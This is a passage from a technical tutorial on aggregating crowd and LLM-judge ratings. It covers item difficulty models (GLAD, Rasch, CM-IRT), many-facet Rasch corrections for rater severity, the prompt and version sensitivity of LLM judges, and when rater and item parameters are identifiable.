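GLAD uses the same expectation-maximisation loop as the Dawid-Skene model, but its M-step can't be solved by simple counting, so it uses gradient ascent to improve the estimates of rater ability and item difficulty. Priors discourage extreme estimates, and a developer who knows some of the true labels can hold those labels fixed. Whitehill and colleagues fitted the model to a million images in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

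Wullschleger and colleagues fit the Rasch, 2PL and 3PL models with a similar loop:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer key. Set each rater's ability according to how often they agree with it, on a scale from −1 to 1, and each item's difficulty according to how split its votes are.
2. In the trait step, hold the key fixed and adjust the abilities, difficulties and other parameters so that they explain the observed labels better.
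3. In the label step, hold these parameters fixed and recompute the probability of every possible label for every item with Bayes' rule, treating all labels as equally common beforehand.
4. Repeat the trait and label steps, 10,000 times in their experiments.

From the second round on, the key gives a probability for each label, and the trait step uses these probabilities as fractional weights, as the Dawid-Skene model does. The trait step keeps a distribution over each parameter, whereas GLAD's M-step keeps only the best value. Wullschleger and colleagues did not estimate the labels in the same way because they found that the result depended heavily on the prior for the labels, and the right prior differed between datasets.

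If we leave out the tied comment from the earlier table of six, Dan starts with an ability of 1, Ana and Cara with 0.5, and Ben with 0. Dan's is the highest partly because he never saw the coded greeting. Comments 2 to 5 all start with the same difficulty because each has a two-to-one vote, so the starting values can't distinguish Cara's slip over the kick-off time from a greeting that really is hard to judge. Later rounds can distinguish them only by taking into account who dissented, which requires many more labels than the table has.

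As with the Dawid-Skene model, starting from the majority vote steers the 1PL and 2PL models away from an equally good solution in which every label is reversed.

Whitehill and colleagues showed in a simulation with 50 raters and 1,000 images that modelling item difficulty can reduce labelling errors. Every rater labelled the easy half of the images correctly. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD, which models difficulty, mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but the errors only make sense if the ratio was reversed, with about two good raters and 48 bad ones. With 48 good raters, majority vote would almost never be wrong.

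Modeling difficulty clearly helps when the ratio is reversed, with two good raters and 48 bad ones. Over all the images, good raters are right 97.5% of the time and bad raters 77%. A model that ignores difficulty and weights votes by the log odds of being right should therefore give a good rater about three times the weight of a bad one. On the hard images, a good rater should get about 18 times the weight. The bad raters' accuracy on easy images gives them too much weight on hard ones, where the 48 of them can then outvote the two experts.

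The tests on real images are less informative about difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues collected 3,572 labels from 20 online workers, who judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, and majority vote matched them on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. But GLAD also weights raters by ability, and the experiment didn't include Dawid-Skene, so the gain may not come from modeling difficulty.

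### Joining difficulty to particular confusions

*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that GLAD gives a rater the same accuracy on an item whichever label is correct. The Rasch, 2PL and 3PL models as written above share this restriction. These models add a difficulty for each item, but they replace the rater's confusion matrix with a single ability. A single ability can't accurately describe Ben, who is good at spotting toxic comments but bad at recognising harmless ones.

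Han and colleagues give each rater two abilities, one for positive items and one for negative items. They subtract the item's difficulty from the ability that applies, and keep the discrimination and guessing parameters of the three-parameter logistic (3PL) model. Without the item parameters, their model is the Dawid-Skene model for two labels.

With more than two labels, a model also has to say which wrong label the rater will choose. The simplest option is to spread the errors evenly over the other labels. Wullschleger and colleagues propose a richer one, Confusion-Matrix IRT (CM-IRT), where IRT stands for item response theory. The probability that rater $j$ recognises an item of class $k$ is

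$$p_{ij}(k) = g_i + (1-g_i)\,\sigma\big(\lambda_i (a_j + \delta_{jk} - d_i)\big),$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is the rater's particular strength or weakness on that class. If the rater fails to recognise the item, a table $E_j$ supplies the mistake:

$$p(y_{ij} = l \mid z_i = k) = \big(1 - p_{ij}(k)\big)\, E_j(k,l) \quad \text{for } l \neq k.$$

Suppose a rater's ability on tiger sharks, including the adjustment for the class, is 1, and 90% of the rater's mistakes on them are "great white". On a clear photograph of difficulty 0, with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, the rater says "tiger shark" 73% of the time and "great white" 24%. On a murky photograph of difficulty 2, the figures are 27% and 66%. In this model, difficulty changes how often the rater errs but not how the mistakes are divided among the other labels. A photograph that makes a tiger shark look like a whale would violate this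 assumption.

CM-IRT needs as many free numbers per rater as Dawid-Skene does, and between one and three more for each item.

### Whether real ratings show varying difficulty

One way to test for item difficulty is to check whether a model without it could have produced the data. Han and colleagues fitted 18 models with different combinations of rater and item parameters, and simulated new ratings from each. In one of their two datasets, the same five dentists judged about 4,000 dental X-rays for early decay. In the other, nearly 200 online workers judged subsets of about 3,000 sentence pairs for whether one sentence follows from the other.

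On the X-rays, the Dawid-Skene model reproduced how many positive ratings each dentist gave but not how the votes split on each X-ray. It predicted too little agreement because it ignored differences in difficulty between X-rays, and adding difficulty fixed this. For example, if five raters are each right 80% of the time on every item, all five are right on 33% of items. If they are each right 98% of the time on half the items and 62% on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80%, but all five are right on 50% of items.

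Han and colleagues also scored how well each model predicted a rating from all the others, again as a log probability (nearer zero is better). Adding difficulty to Dawid-Skene improved the score on the X-rays from −8,750 to −8,699, and adding discrimination and guessing as well improved it to −8,679. But a Rasch model with only one ability per dentist scored −8,211, though it failed to reproduce the votes per X-ray, so the best model depends on which test is used.

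On the sentence pairs, adding difficulty to Dawid-Skene made prediction slightly worse (−5,097 against −5,084), and no model reproduced the votes per item well. The best score of all 18, −4,738, came from a model with item difficulty and no rater parameters. The items probably did differ in difficulty, but modelling difficulty together with rater parameters did not improve prediction. These workers each judged far fewer items than the dentists did, and more of them answered at random. Neither test compares the inferred labels with known answers, so good results don't guarantee better labels.

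### How well the parameters and labels come out

Wullschleger and colleagues had known answers for six datasets of images, text and music. They first tested how much a missing answer key matters by fitting each model twice, once with the correct labels and once without them, and measuring the correlation between the two sets of estimates. Without the labels, the models estimated ability reliably on every dataset except CIFAR10N, a set of small photographs with three labels each. Their estimates of difficulty were less accurate and less consistent. Discrimination was harder still to estimate, and guessing was generally the hardest. A high correlation means that the model works well without the key, but it doesn't confirm that the estimated difficulty matches anything people would recognise as difficulty.

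This ranking is expected given the amounts of data. The average rater gave between 34 and about 2,600 labels, depending on the dataset, while five of the six datasets have only three to ten labels per item. The exception, CIFAR10H, has 51 labels per photograph, yet the 2PL and 3PL models recovered difficulty especially badly there. Its raters were right 95% of the time, and when nearly everyone gets an item right, the votes give little information about how easy it is.

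The second experiment compared the inferred labels with the correct ones. The scores below are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 when every label is right. The 1PL column shows results for a model that spreads errors evenly over the wrong labels, and the CM-IRT column shows results for a model that includes difficulty and discrimination but no guessing.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | MACE | GLAD | 1PL | CM-IRT |
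|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 0.8115 | 0.8429 | 0.8227 | 0.8236 | 0.8246 | 0.8438 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 0.6935 | 0.7714 | 0.7979 | 0.7875 | 0.7956 | 0.7937 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 0.8891 | 0.9151 | 0.9155 | 0.9175 | 0.9184 | 0.9164 |
| Sentence pairs | 10.0 | 0.9167 | 0.9291 | 0.9221 | 0.9264 | 0.9193 | 0.9305 |
| CIFAR10H | 51.4 | 0.9925 | 0.9929 | 0.9925 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.9925 |
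| CIFAR10N | 3.0 | 0.9116 | 0.9079 | 0.9114 | 0.9117 | 0.9116 | 0.9151 |

An item response model had the best F1 on four of the six datasets: the animals, the film reviews, the sentence pairs and CIFAR10N. The best version led the best other method by only 0.001 to 0.003, and picking the best of six versions after seeing the results slightly overstates how well these models do. The stronger argument for CM-IRT is that it didn't do badly on any dataset. Its mean F1 over the six datasets is 0.899, compared with 0.893 or 0.894 for the other rater-aware models in the table and 0.869 for majority vote.

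Most of these gains come from modelling the raters. On the lookalike animals, where people confuse particular pairs of species, the two models with confusion matrices did clearly better than the others, and adding difficulty to the matrices improved the result by about 0.001. On the music genres, each rater gave 67 labels on average, too few to fill a ten-class matrix, and the simpler MACE and 1PL models did better than Dawid-Skene. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced some raters' labels on the animals with random ones, Dawid-Skene did better than the item response models if there were few such raters and worse if there were many.

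Modeling difficulty made a bigger difference to the probabilities attached to the labels. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On the film reviews, GLAD scored 0.069, against 0.075 for both Dawid-Skene and MACE. On the sentence pairs, GLAD scored 0.055, against 0.066 for Dawid-Skene and 0.069 for MACE. This fits the algebra above, since with two labels GLAD's difficulty parameter mainly controls how certain the answer is. Dawid-Skene tends to be overconfident, probably in part because it treats hard items as if they were average.

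### When difficulty is worth its cost in data

Labelling more items gives a model more evidence about each rater, but only more labels on an item help to estimate that item's difficulty. With three yes-or-no labels on an item, the vote is either unanimous or two to one. The 3PL model infers three parameters and a latent label from that vote, so its estimates for the item depend mostly on the prior.

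On 16 datasets with two possible labels, Singer and colleagues found that GLAD had a balanced accuracy of 0.812, hardly better than majority vote (0.809) and well below Dawid-Skene (0.844). Balanced accuracy gives the rare label and the common one equal weight. On the two datasets with fewer than five labels per item, GLAD fell to 0.732, below majority vote at 0.786. Two datasets are a small sample, and GLAD did no worse than majority vote on CIFAR10N with three labels per item, so five labels per item is a rough threshold at best.

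Whether a model can estimate item difficulty depends on more than the number of labels per item. The phrase game data that Paun and colleagues analysed have a median of seven labels per item, but were too sparse for their model of rater ability and item difficulty, which needs a separate difficulty for each of the four classes. On the three datasets where they could fit that model, adding difficulty to the hierarchical Dawid-Skene model improved the prediction of held-out labels on one and made it slightly worse on the other two.

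Singer and colleagues' own model, CC-Rasch, gives each rater an ability for each class and each item a difficulty for each class. A coded greeting can then be hard to recognise if it is toxic but easy to recognise if it is harmless. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.847, only 0.003 above Dawid-Skene. It found 86% of the cases with the rarer label on average, compared with 81% for Dawid-Skene, but this gain can come with many false alarms. On a set of product labels with three labels per item, CC-Rasch found 83% of the rare cases and Dawid-Skene found 64%, but CC-Rasch's F1 averaged over the classes was lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.84. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, Dawid-Skene was better on both measures.

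A model of the raters is usually enough for a developer who only needs one final label per item, and estimating a separate difficulty for each item is hard to justify with only three or four ratings per item. Modeling difficulty is more useful when raters judged different selections of items, because estimates of their ability then have to account for who got the harder ones. It also helps when a few experts work among many weaker raters, or when a later step uses the model's probabilities, for example to decide which items need another opinion. In these cases, a sensible minimum is five to ten ratings per item and a prior that pools information across items.

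Sometimes the item parameters are the goal. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the 2PL model to the answers of a panel of language models to find test questions with wrong answer keys. People can use such estimates to decide where to look, but not to tell what is wrong. An ambiguous comment and an unclear photograph can both get a low discrimination estimate. A rater with a valid minority view can also get a low ability estimate, a danger that Wullschleger and colleagues acknowledge.

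## Rater severity on rating scales, for human and LLM judges

Rater ability and item difficulty only make sense when there is a right label to find. There isn't one when an examiner marks an essay out of 20 or someone rates a comment's civility from 1 to 5. On such scales, raters often differ mainly in how severe they are. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) describes the standard response in language exams, which is to train the raters and then show that they agree well enough. Even so, a candidate's result can depend on whether they happen to get a lenient examiner. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, estimates each rater's severity and adjusts the scores for it. Researchers now also apply it to LLM judges, large language models that score texts or other models' answers.

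### How the model adjusts a score

The basic Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability. The many-facet version adds the rater as a further influence, or facet, and handles scales with several steps. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, write it in terms of the odds that rater $j$ gives item $i$ a score of $k$ on criterion $c$ and not the score just below:

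$$\log \frac{p(y_{icj} = k)}{p(y_{icj} = k-1)} = q_i - \delta_c - s_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the item, and $\delta_c$ is the difficulty of the criterion. For example, high marks for argument may be harder to get than high marks for spelling. The rater's severity is $s_j$, and the threshold $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up to score $k$ from the score below. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds, and adding one logit to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

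Suppose Ben rates civility from 1 to 5 and has a severity of 2. The only criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds for the four steps are −3, −1, 1 and 3. For a comment of quality 0, a rater of severity 0 has log-odds of 3, 1, −1 and −3 for the four steps. The scores from 1 to 5 then have probabilities of 1%, 21%, 56%, 21% and 1%, with an average of 3. Ben's log-odds are all lower by 2, so his most likely score is 2 and his average is 2.02.

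To adjust a score, we find the quality at which the rater's expected score matches the actual one. If Ben's scores for a comment average 2, its quality is about 0, whereas the same average from a rater of severity 0 implies a quality of about −2. A 2 from Ben is therefore equivalent to a 3 from the other rater.

Ben's severity lowers his average score by a full point in the middle of the scale but by only about a quarter of a point near the top. A very civil comment of quality 6 gets an average of 4.95 from the rater of severity 0 and 4.71 from Ben, because neither can score above the scale's maximum. Adding one point to all of Ben's scores would therefore overcorrect the ones near the top.

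Linacre and colleagues tried the model on a certification exam for technicians who prepare tissue samples. Fifteen trained judges scored 287 candidates on 15 tasks, from 0 to 3. Three judges divided each candidate's tasks among them, in combinations that varied across candidates so that all the judges could be compared. The judges' severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. After adjustment for severity, one candidate with 25 of 45 points had an estimated ability of 0.43 logits, and another with 33 points had 0.41. A pass mark of 30 raw points would have passed only the second. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.27, though, so the difference between the adjusted scores is too small to tell which candidate was better.

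The formula also assumes that all raters use the scale in the same way. Some raters avoid the top and bottom scores, and a single severity value can't describe that habit. A variant of the formula gives each rater separate thresholds. When Linacre and colleagues fitted this variant, the gap between the most severe judge and the third most severe widened from 0.28 to 0.74 logits, so the estimated difference in severity depends partly on whether raters share thresholds.

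### Anchoring new raters to a human scale

Severity is relative. If a developer fits the model to a panel of LLM judges alone, a strictness that all of them share will look like low quality in the items. Anchoring avoids this by using a scale that already exists:

1. Fit the model to human ratings, which gives the quality of each item and the difficulty of each criterion.
2. Hold those values fixed.
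3. Fit the new raters' scores for the same items, and estimate only the severities of the new raters and, usually, the thresholds.

If a new rater gives an average score of about 2 to the comments that humans placed at quality 0, then with the thresholds from the example above, that rater's severity is 2. The scale is now fixed, so other new raters can't shift it towards their own ratings.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) anchored nine LLMs in this way. The human scale came from 50,070 social media comments, rated by 11,143 people on ten questions ranging from general sentiment to calls for genocide. The LLMs answered the same questions for 70 of those comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. A high score means a comment is hateful, so a "severe" rater is less likely to call a comment hateful, the reverse of the everyday sense.

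All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, meaning that they rated content as hateful more readily. Their severity estimates ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater at zero on the human scale, these estimates multiply the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by 1.2 and 3.6, respectively. In a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to rate content as hateful less readily (the correlation between capability and severity was 0.52).

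### Why correlation hides severity

Developers usually check an LLM judge by correlating its scores with human scores. Suppose humans give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points, and a judge gives them 250, 450 and 650. The correlation is 1, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the correlation. But with a pass mark of 600, two essays pass under the human scores and only one under the judge's.

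In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the size of this effect, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and total scores could range from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. The 219-point gap between them has a 95% confidence interval of 212 to 226. But all twelve judges' correlations with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56, and the strictest judge's correlation was slightly higher than the most lenient judge's (0.53 against 0.50).

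The human marks came from essay-correction websites that don't document their raters, so it is uncertain how far any judge departs from a proper human standard. This doesn't affect the spread between the judges. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays, after the provider withdrew access to the twelfth. Their spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained humans who had marked each set differed by about 1%. Eleven judges would naturally span a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

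Severity on this scale changes which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human marks but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. When Sunkavalli estimated the judge's average offset from 100 human-marked essays and removed it, these wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. Across the panel, the same correction reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160, or to 167 with only ten human-marked essays. Most of the error remained because judges also disagree about particular essays. Differences in average severity accounted for 17% of the variance in scores, and disagreements specific to one judge and one essay accounted for another 14%.

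Severity mattered less for choosing between judges. Correcting for it changed the judges' ranking by agreement with humans no more than chance would, although the test could only have detected large changes. Developers need to account for a constant offset if they set a pass mark or combine scores from several judges, but they can mostly ignore it if they only need to rank essays.

Human and LLM ratings can also put comments in a similar order but on different scales. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the LLMs' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human order. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher on the LLMs' scale than on the humans', so a given score did not mean the same thing on both.

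### When severity is not constant

Anchoring assumes that the relative difficulty of the criteria is the same for a new rater as for the original raters. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by allowing each LLM a separate severity for each question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of LLM and question, this severity differed significantly from the LLM's general severity. All nine LLMs applied the overall label "hate speech" even more readily than expected, but they were generally less ready than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 88% of both humans and LLMs judged one comment about disabled people to be violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the LLMs called it genocidal. The LLMs may read the extreme questions more literally than humans do.

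Severity also depended on whom a comment was about. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. These differences matter more for fairness than average severity does, because a single correction for each LLM would not remove them.

On essays, the offset can vary with quality. Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays and 216 below for the strongest. Part of that pattern is a statistical artefact, because some essays with the highest human marks were scored generously by chance, and any second rater would mark them lower. To remove the artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human's marks and compared the judges with the other human. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they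 did not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. A developer would therefore have to check for compression on each new task.

An LLM judge's severity can change between model versions, even when the essays and instructions stay the same. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered ENEM scores by an average of 133 points, and switching from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. If a school changed versions between two years, its pupils would appear to have got worse or better. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study with a probability of at least 86%. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

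Small changes to the prompt have similar effects. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, which made four of the nine LLMs significantly slower to flag and divided their odds of moving up a step by between 1.31 and 1.84. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, examined even smaller changes: typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. They used the graded response model, in which the probability of a score of at least $k$ is

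$$p(y_{ip} \geq k) = \sigma\big(\lambda_p (q_i - \beta_{pk})\big).$$

Each prompt wording $p$ replaces the rater and has its own discrimination $\lambda_p$ and thresholds $\beta_{pk}$, while the quality $q_i$ is the same for all wordings. A wording that makes the judge stricter has higher thresholds.

Choi and colleagues computed two measures from the fitted model. One is how much the spread of quality among items with the same score varies between prompt wordings, which should be at most 10%. The other is reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, which should be at least 0.70. None of the seven judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met both standards on all 20 criteria. When they judged images, reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96) but the variation between wordings was 16% to 132%, so precise results under one prompt were a poor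 guide to results under another. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, more detailed instructions cut the variation from 28% to 10%, and also asking it to reason first cut it to 1%. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, adding the reasoning step to the same detailed instructions raised the variation from 21% to 47%.

### What remains after correcting for severity

A severity correction is only worth making if the judge and the humans are scoring the same quality. To check this, Choi and colleagues compared quality estimates based on the judges' scores with estimates based on human scores. For text, the judges' estimates rose steadily with the human scores but at a different rate, which rescaling could partly fix. For some image tasks, the judges' estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. In those tasks, the judges were probably responding to something else, and correcting the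 scale would not help.

Choi and colleagues also measured the distance between the judge and human distributions of quality, and treated a large distance as a possible sign of strictness or leniency. That reading is doubtful because they fitted the model to judges and humans separately, with the average quality set near zero each time. If a judge scored every answer one point lower than the humans did, the quality estimates would be the same and only the thresholds would reflect the strictness. Anchoring is better suited to detecting such strictness.

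Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether humans and LLMs struggle with the same cases once severity is accounted for. Eight people and 17 small open-weight LLMs had rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group and computed a "residual hardness" for every summary on every criterion:

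$$H = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \left|y_r - \hat{y}_r\right|,$$

where $R$ is the number of raters, $y_r$ the score a rater gave and $\hat{y}_r$ the score the fitted model predicts. The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their residual hardness had a correlation of only 0.15. Limiting the comparison to the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 and left the one for hardness at 0.09.

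Averages over three or eight people are noisy, and noise alone would lower the second figure. The differences between criteria are stronger evidence. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual was above the median for its group. On consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the LLMs and 51% for the humans, while on coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking a summary against its source may be particularly difficult for small LLMs.

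A summary can have large residuals even when it is easy to judge. The model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria, so a fluent summary with a false claim will have large residuals on consistency even if every rater spots the claim. Residual hardness was closely associated with disagreement among the human raters, but much less so among the LLMs. Cong and colleagues therefore treat residual hardness as a diagnostic rather than a property of the summary.

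The many-facet model also treats a rater's scores on different criteria as separate evidence. But raters often let one overall impression affect all their scores (the halo effect). In Sunkavalli's audit, asking six of the LLM judges to score each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the leftover correlation between criteria, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Human examiners also showed a halo effect, and the audit found no good evidence that the LLMs' was worse.

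### Raters who order the items differently

Severity moves all of a rater's scores up or down together. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that a facets model therefore assumes that every rater, however strict, is more likely to pass a better student than a worse one. This assumption fails if raters disagree about which of two items is worse. For example, some raters may find a joke with an ethnic slur more racist than a calm argument for closing the borders, while others think the reverse. No choice of severities can reproduce both orders, because the model gives each comment a single quality value.

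Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, give each comment a separate score for each group of raters. Ten people labelled 3,000 Italian social media comments on immigration as racist or not. The probability that rater $j$ calls comment $i$ racist is

$$p(y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi\big(\lambda_j\, \theta_{i,g(j)} - \gamma_j\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability much as the logistic function does. The rater belongs to group $g(j)$, and $\theta_{i,g(j)}$ is how racist the comment is on that group's scale. The discrimination $\lambda_j$ shows how closely the rater follows the scale, and a high threshold $\gamma_j$ means that the rater is slow to call a comment racist. The researchers didn't choose the groups or their number in advance. The fitting procedure assigns every rater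 to exactly one group and uses a prior (a Dirichlet process) that allows as many groups as the data support.

It found two groups, one of six raters and one of four. The two groups' scores for the comments had a correlation of 0.60. Both groups rated comments full of insults and stereotypes as racist and neutral news reports as not racist. They disagreed mainly about comments expressing political opinions, where hostility was implied or ambiguous.

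Severity still mattered within each group. In the larger group, the rater with the strictest threshold flagged 379 comments. According to the formula, this rater had an even chance of flagging a comment 1.4 standard deviations above average on the group's scale, while another rater in the group had an even chance of flagging an average comment. A model with groups but no thresholds would have overstated how much these two raters differed in outlook.

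Ten is a small number of raters to divide into groups, and these ten had similar social backgrounds, so the two groups can't represent wider sections of the public. Cucco and colleagues also assumed that everyone labelled in earnest, so their model would treat a careless rater as one with low discrimination or an odd threshold. Even with more raters, such a model would give a developer two scores for each comment and no statistical reason to prefer one. If one group finds a comment racist and the other doesn't, somebody has to decide whose scale the final label should follow.

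## When rater bias and item difficulty can be told apart

No amount of data can settle whose scale a label should follow, and some factual questions can't be answered either unless the ratings are collected under the right design. A parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value uniquely. When it isn't, two different sets of rater and item parameters give every possible table of ratings the same probability, so collecting more ratings of the same kind can't distinguish between them. The fitting software still returns an answer, often without a warning.

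### Shifts, scales and flipped labels

Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in a Rasch model changes no prediction, because the model uses only the gap $a_j - d_i$. The same is true of adding 1 to every quality and every severity on a rating scale. Neither shift changes the rankings of raters or items, so a developer can fix the zero by convention, for example by setting the average severity to zero. In a model with discriminations, the scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination leaves $\lambda_i(a_j - d_i)$ unchanged. Setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1 fixes the scale.

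Flipping the labels, a problem familiar from the Dawid-Skene model, is riskier. In a Rasch model, the flip also reverses the sign of every ability and difficulty. A rater who matched the old latent label with probability $\sigma(a_j - d_i)$ matches the new one with probability

$$\sigma(-a_j + d_i) = 1 - \sigma(a_j - d_i),$$

so the fit is exactly as good. Here too, the assumption that raters are usually right rules the flip out. With four classes there are 24 ways to permute the labels, and the assumption has to hold for each class.

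The flip has no exact counterpart in the 3PL model. With a guessing floor of 0.25, nobody can be wrong more than 75% of the time, so the model can't recast a rater who is right 95% of the time as one who is wrong 95% of the time. The rule that discriminations must be positive also prevents a model from flipping a single item's label by reversing the sign of that item's discrimination, which would barely change the raters' overall accuracy.

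### Raters with no items in common

Suppose each score is the quality of the comment minus the severity of the rater, plus random error. Ana scores comments 1 to 50 for civility and gives an average of 4. Ben scores comments 51 to 100 and gives an average of 3. Perhaps Ben is a point stricter, or perhaps his comments were a point less civil. To get from one explanation to the other, add a constant $c$ to Ben's severity and to the quality of every comment he scored:

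$$(q_i + c) - (s_{\text{Ben}} + c) = q_i - s_{\text{Ben}}.$$

Every predicted score stays the same. Giving each of them another 50,000 comments wouldn't help as long as the two lists stay separate. Setting the average severity to zero doesn't help either, because it fixes one constant and there are two to fix, one for each list.

Suppose Ana and Ben also score the same ten extra comments, and Ana averages 3.9 and Ben 3.1. Comment quality cancels out because both scored the same comments, so the difference of 0.8 estimates how much stricter Ben is. By this estimate, severity accounts for 0.8 of the one-point gap on their separate lists, and comment quality accounts for the other 0.2. If the difference between their scores on a single comment has a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the estimate is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. Ben is almost certainly stricter than Ana, but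 the difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. Forty shared comments would halve the standard error.

If Ana and Ben have no comments in common but each shares ten with Cara, we can still compare them through her. The errors of the two links add up, so the standard error rises to 0.45. In general, raters belong to the same group if a chain of shared items connects them. Severities are comparable within a group, and each separate group adds one constant that the data can't determine. In the certification exam that Linacre and colleagues analysed, judges worked in changing combinations, which kept them all in one group.

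Bayesian software will compare Ana's severity with Ben's even if they rated no comments in common. Suppose each rated 50 comments, and the priors have a standard deviation of 1 for comment quality and 0.5 for rater severity. The average quality of 50 comments drawn from one pool varies very little, so the model attributes about 93% of the gap between their average ratings to severity (ignoring random error). This in effect assumes that comments were assigned to raters at random.

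### Hard items for the experts

Items often aren't assigned to raters at random. A platform may well send its difficult cases to its best raters. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of the hard comments and a novice is right on 90% of the easy ones. A model without a difficulty term, such as Dawid-Skene, will rank the novice higher.

Confusing comment difficulty with rater accuracy can lead a model to trust the wrong rater on the few hard comments that both have judged. Suppose the expert is right on 80% of hard comments and the novice on 55%, toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and the two raters disagree. The expert is right and the novice wrong with probability 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36, and the reverse has probability 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11. The expert's label therefore has a 77% chance of being correct, but a model that uses accuracies of 80% for the expert and 90% for the novice puts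 it at 31%.

A difficulty term alone doesn't fix this. If the expert sees only hard comments and the novice only easy ones, we can add a constant to the expert's ability and to the difficulty of every hard comment without changing any prediction, just as with Ana and Ben. The model needs comments that both have labelled. Once the Rasch model is fitted to data in which the novice is right on 55% of hard comments, it places the expert 1.2 logits above the novice and predicts that the expert would be right on 97% of the easy comments.

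### Errors that raters share

Overlap between raters doesn't protect against mistakes that they make together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are each right 80% of the time on two equally common labels. If they err independently, every pair agrees 68% of the time. If Ben instead copies Cara, those two always agree, while each still agrees with Ana 68% of the time. Solving the agreement equations as if errors were still independent then gives accuracies of 100% for Ben and Cara and 68% for Ana, although the true figure for all three is 80%.

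The copying can't be detected from these three raters' data alone, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates perfectly. A fourth, independent rater would reveal it. Comparing Ana, Ben and the new rater gives Ana an accuracy of 80%, which contradicts the 68% estimate.

Adding raters cannot expose an error that all of them share. Suppose that every rater gives the common reading of a comment 80% of the time, and that the common reading is wrong for one comment in ten, perhaps because no rater recognizes a coded greeting. The agreement rates depend only on the 80%. The model therefore treats the common reading as the latent label and estimates each rater's accuracy at 80%, when it is really 74%. Each additional rater increases the model's confidence in the wrong labels.

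When raters share only some of their errors, adding more raters helps, but only up to a limit. In Kohli's formula, as the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches one divided by the average correlation between raters' errors. The nine models Kohli tested were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited panel of similar models would be equivalent to 2.6.

### When ratings determine the confusion matrices

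If items are assigned to raters at random, all items in a class are equally hard, and raters err independently given the latent label, a confusion-matrix model with two labels needs at least three raters. With two raters, the model has five unknowns: two error rates per rater and the share of toxic items. The table of how often each combination of labels occurs has four cells, but the frequencies must sum to one, so it provides only three free numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and eight cells, which provide seven free numbers, just enough to match the unknowns.

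Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, give conditions for any number of classes. They divide the raters into three groups and make these assumptions:

- Every class occurs, and every rater labels some of the items.
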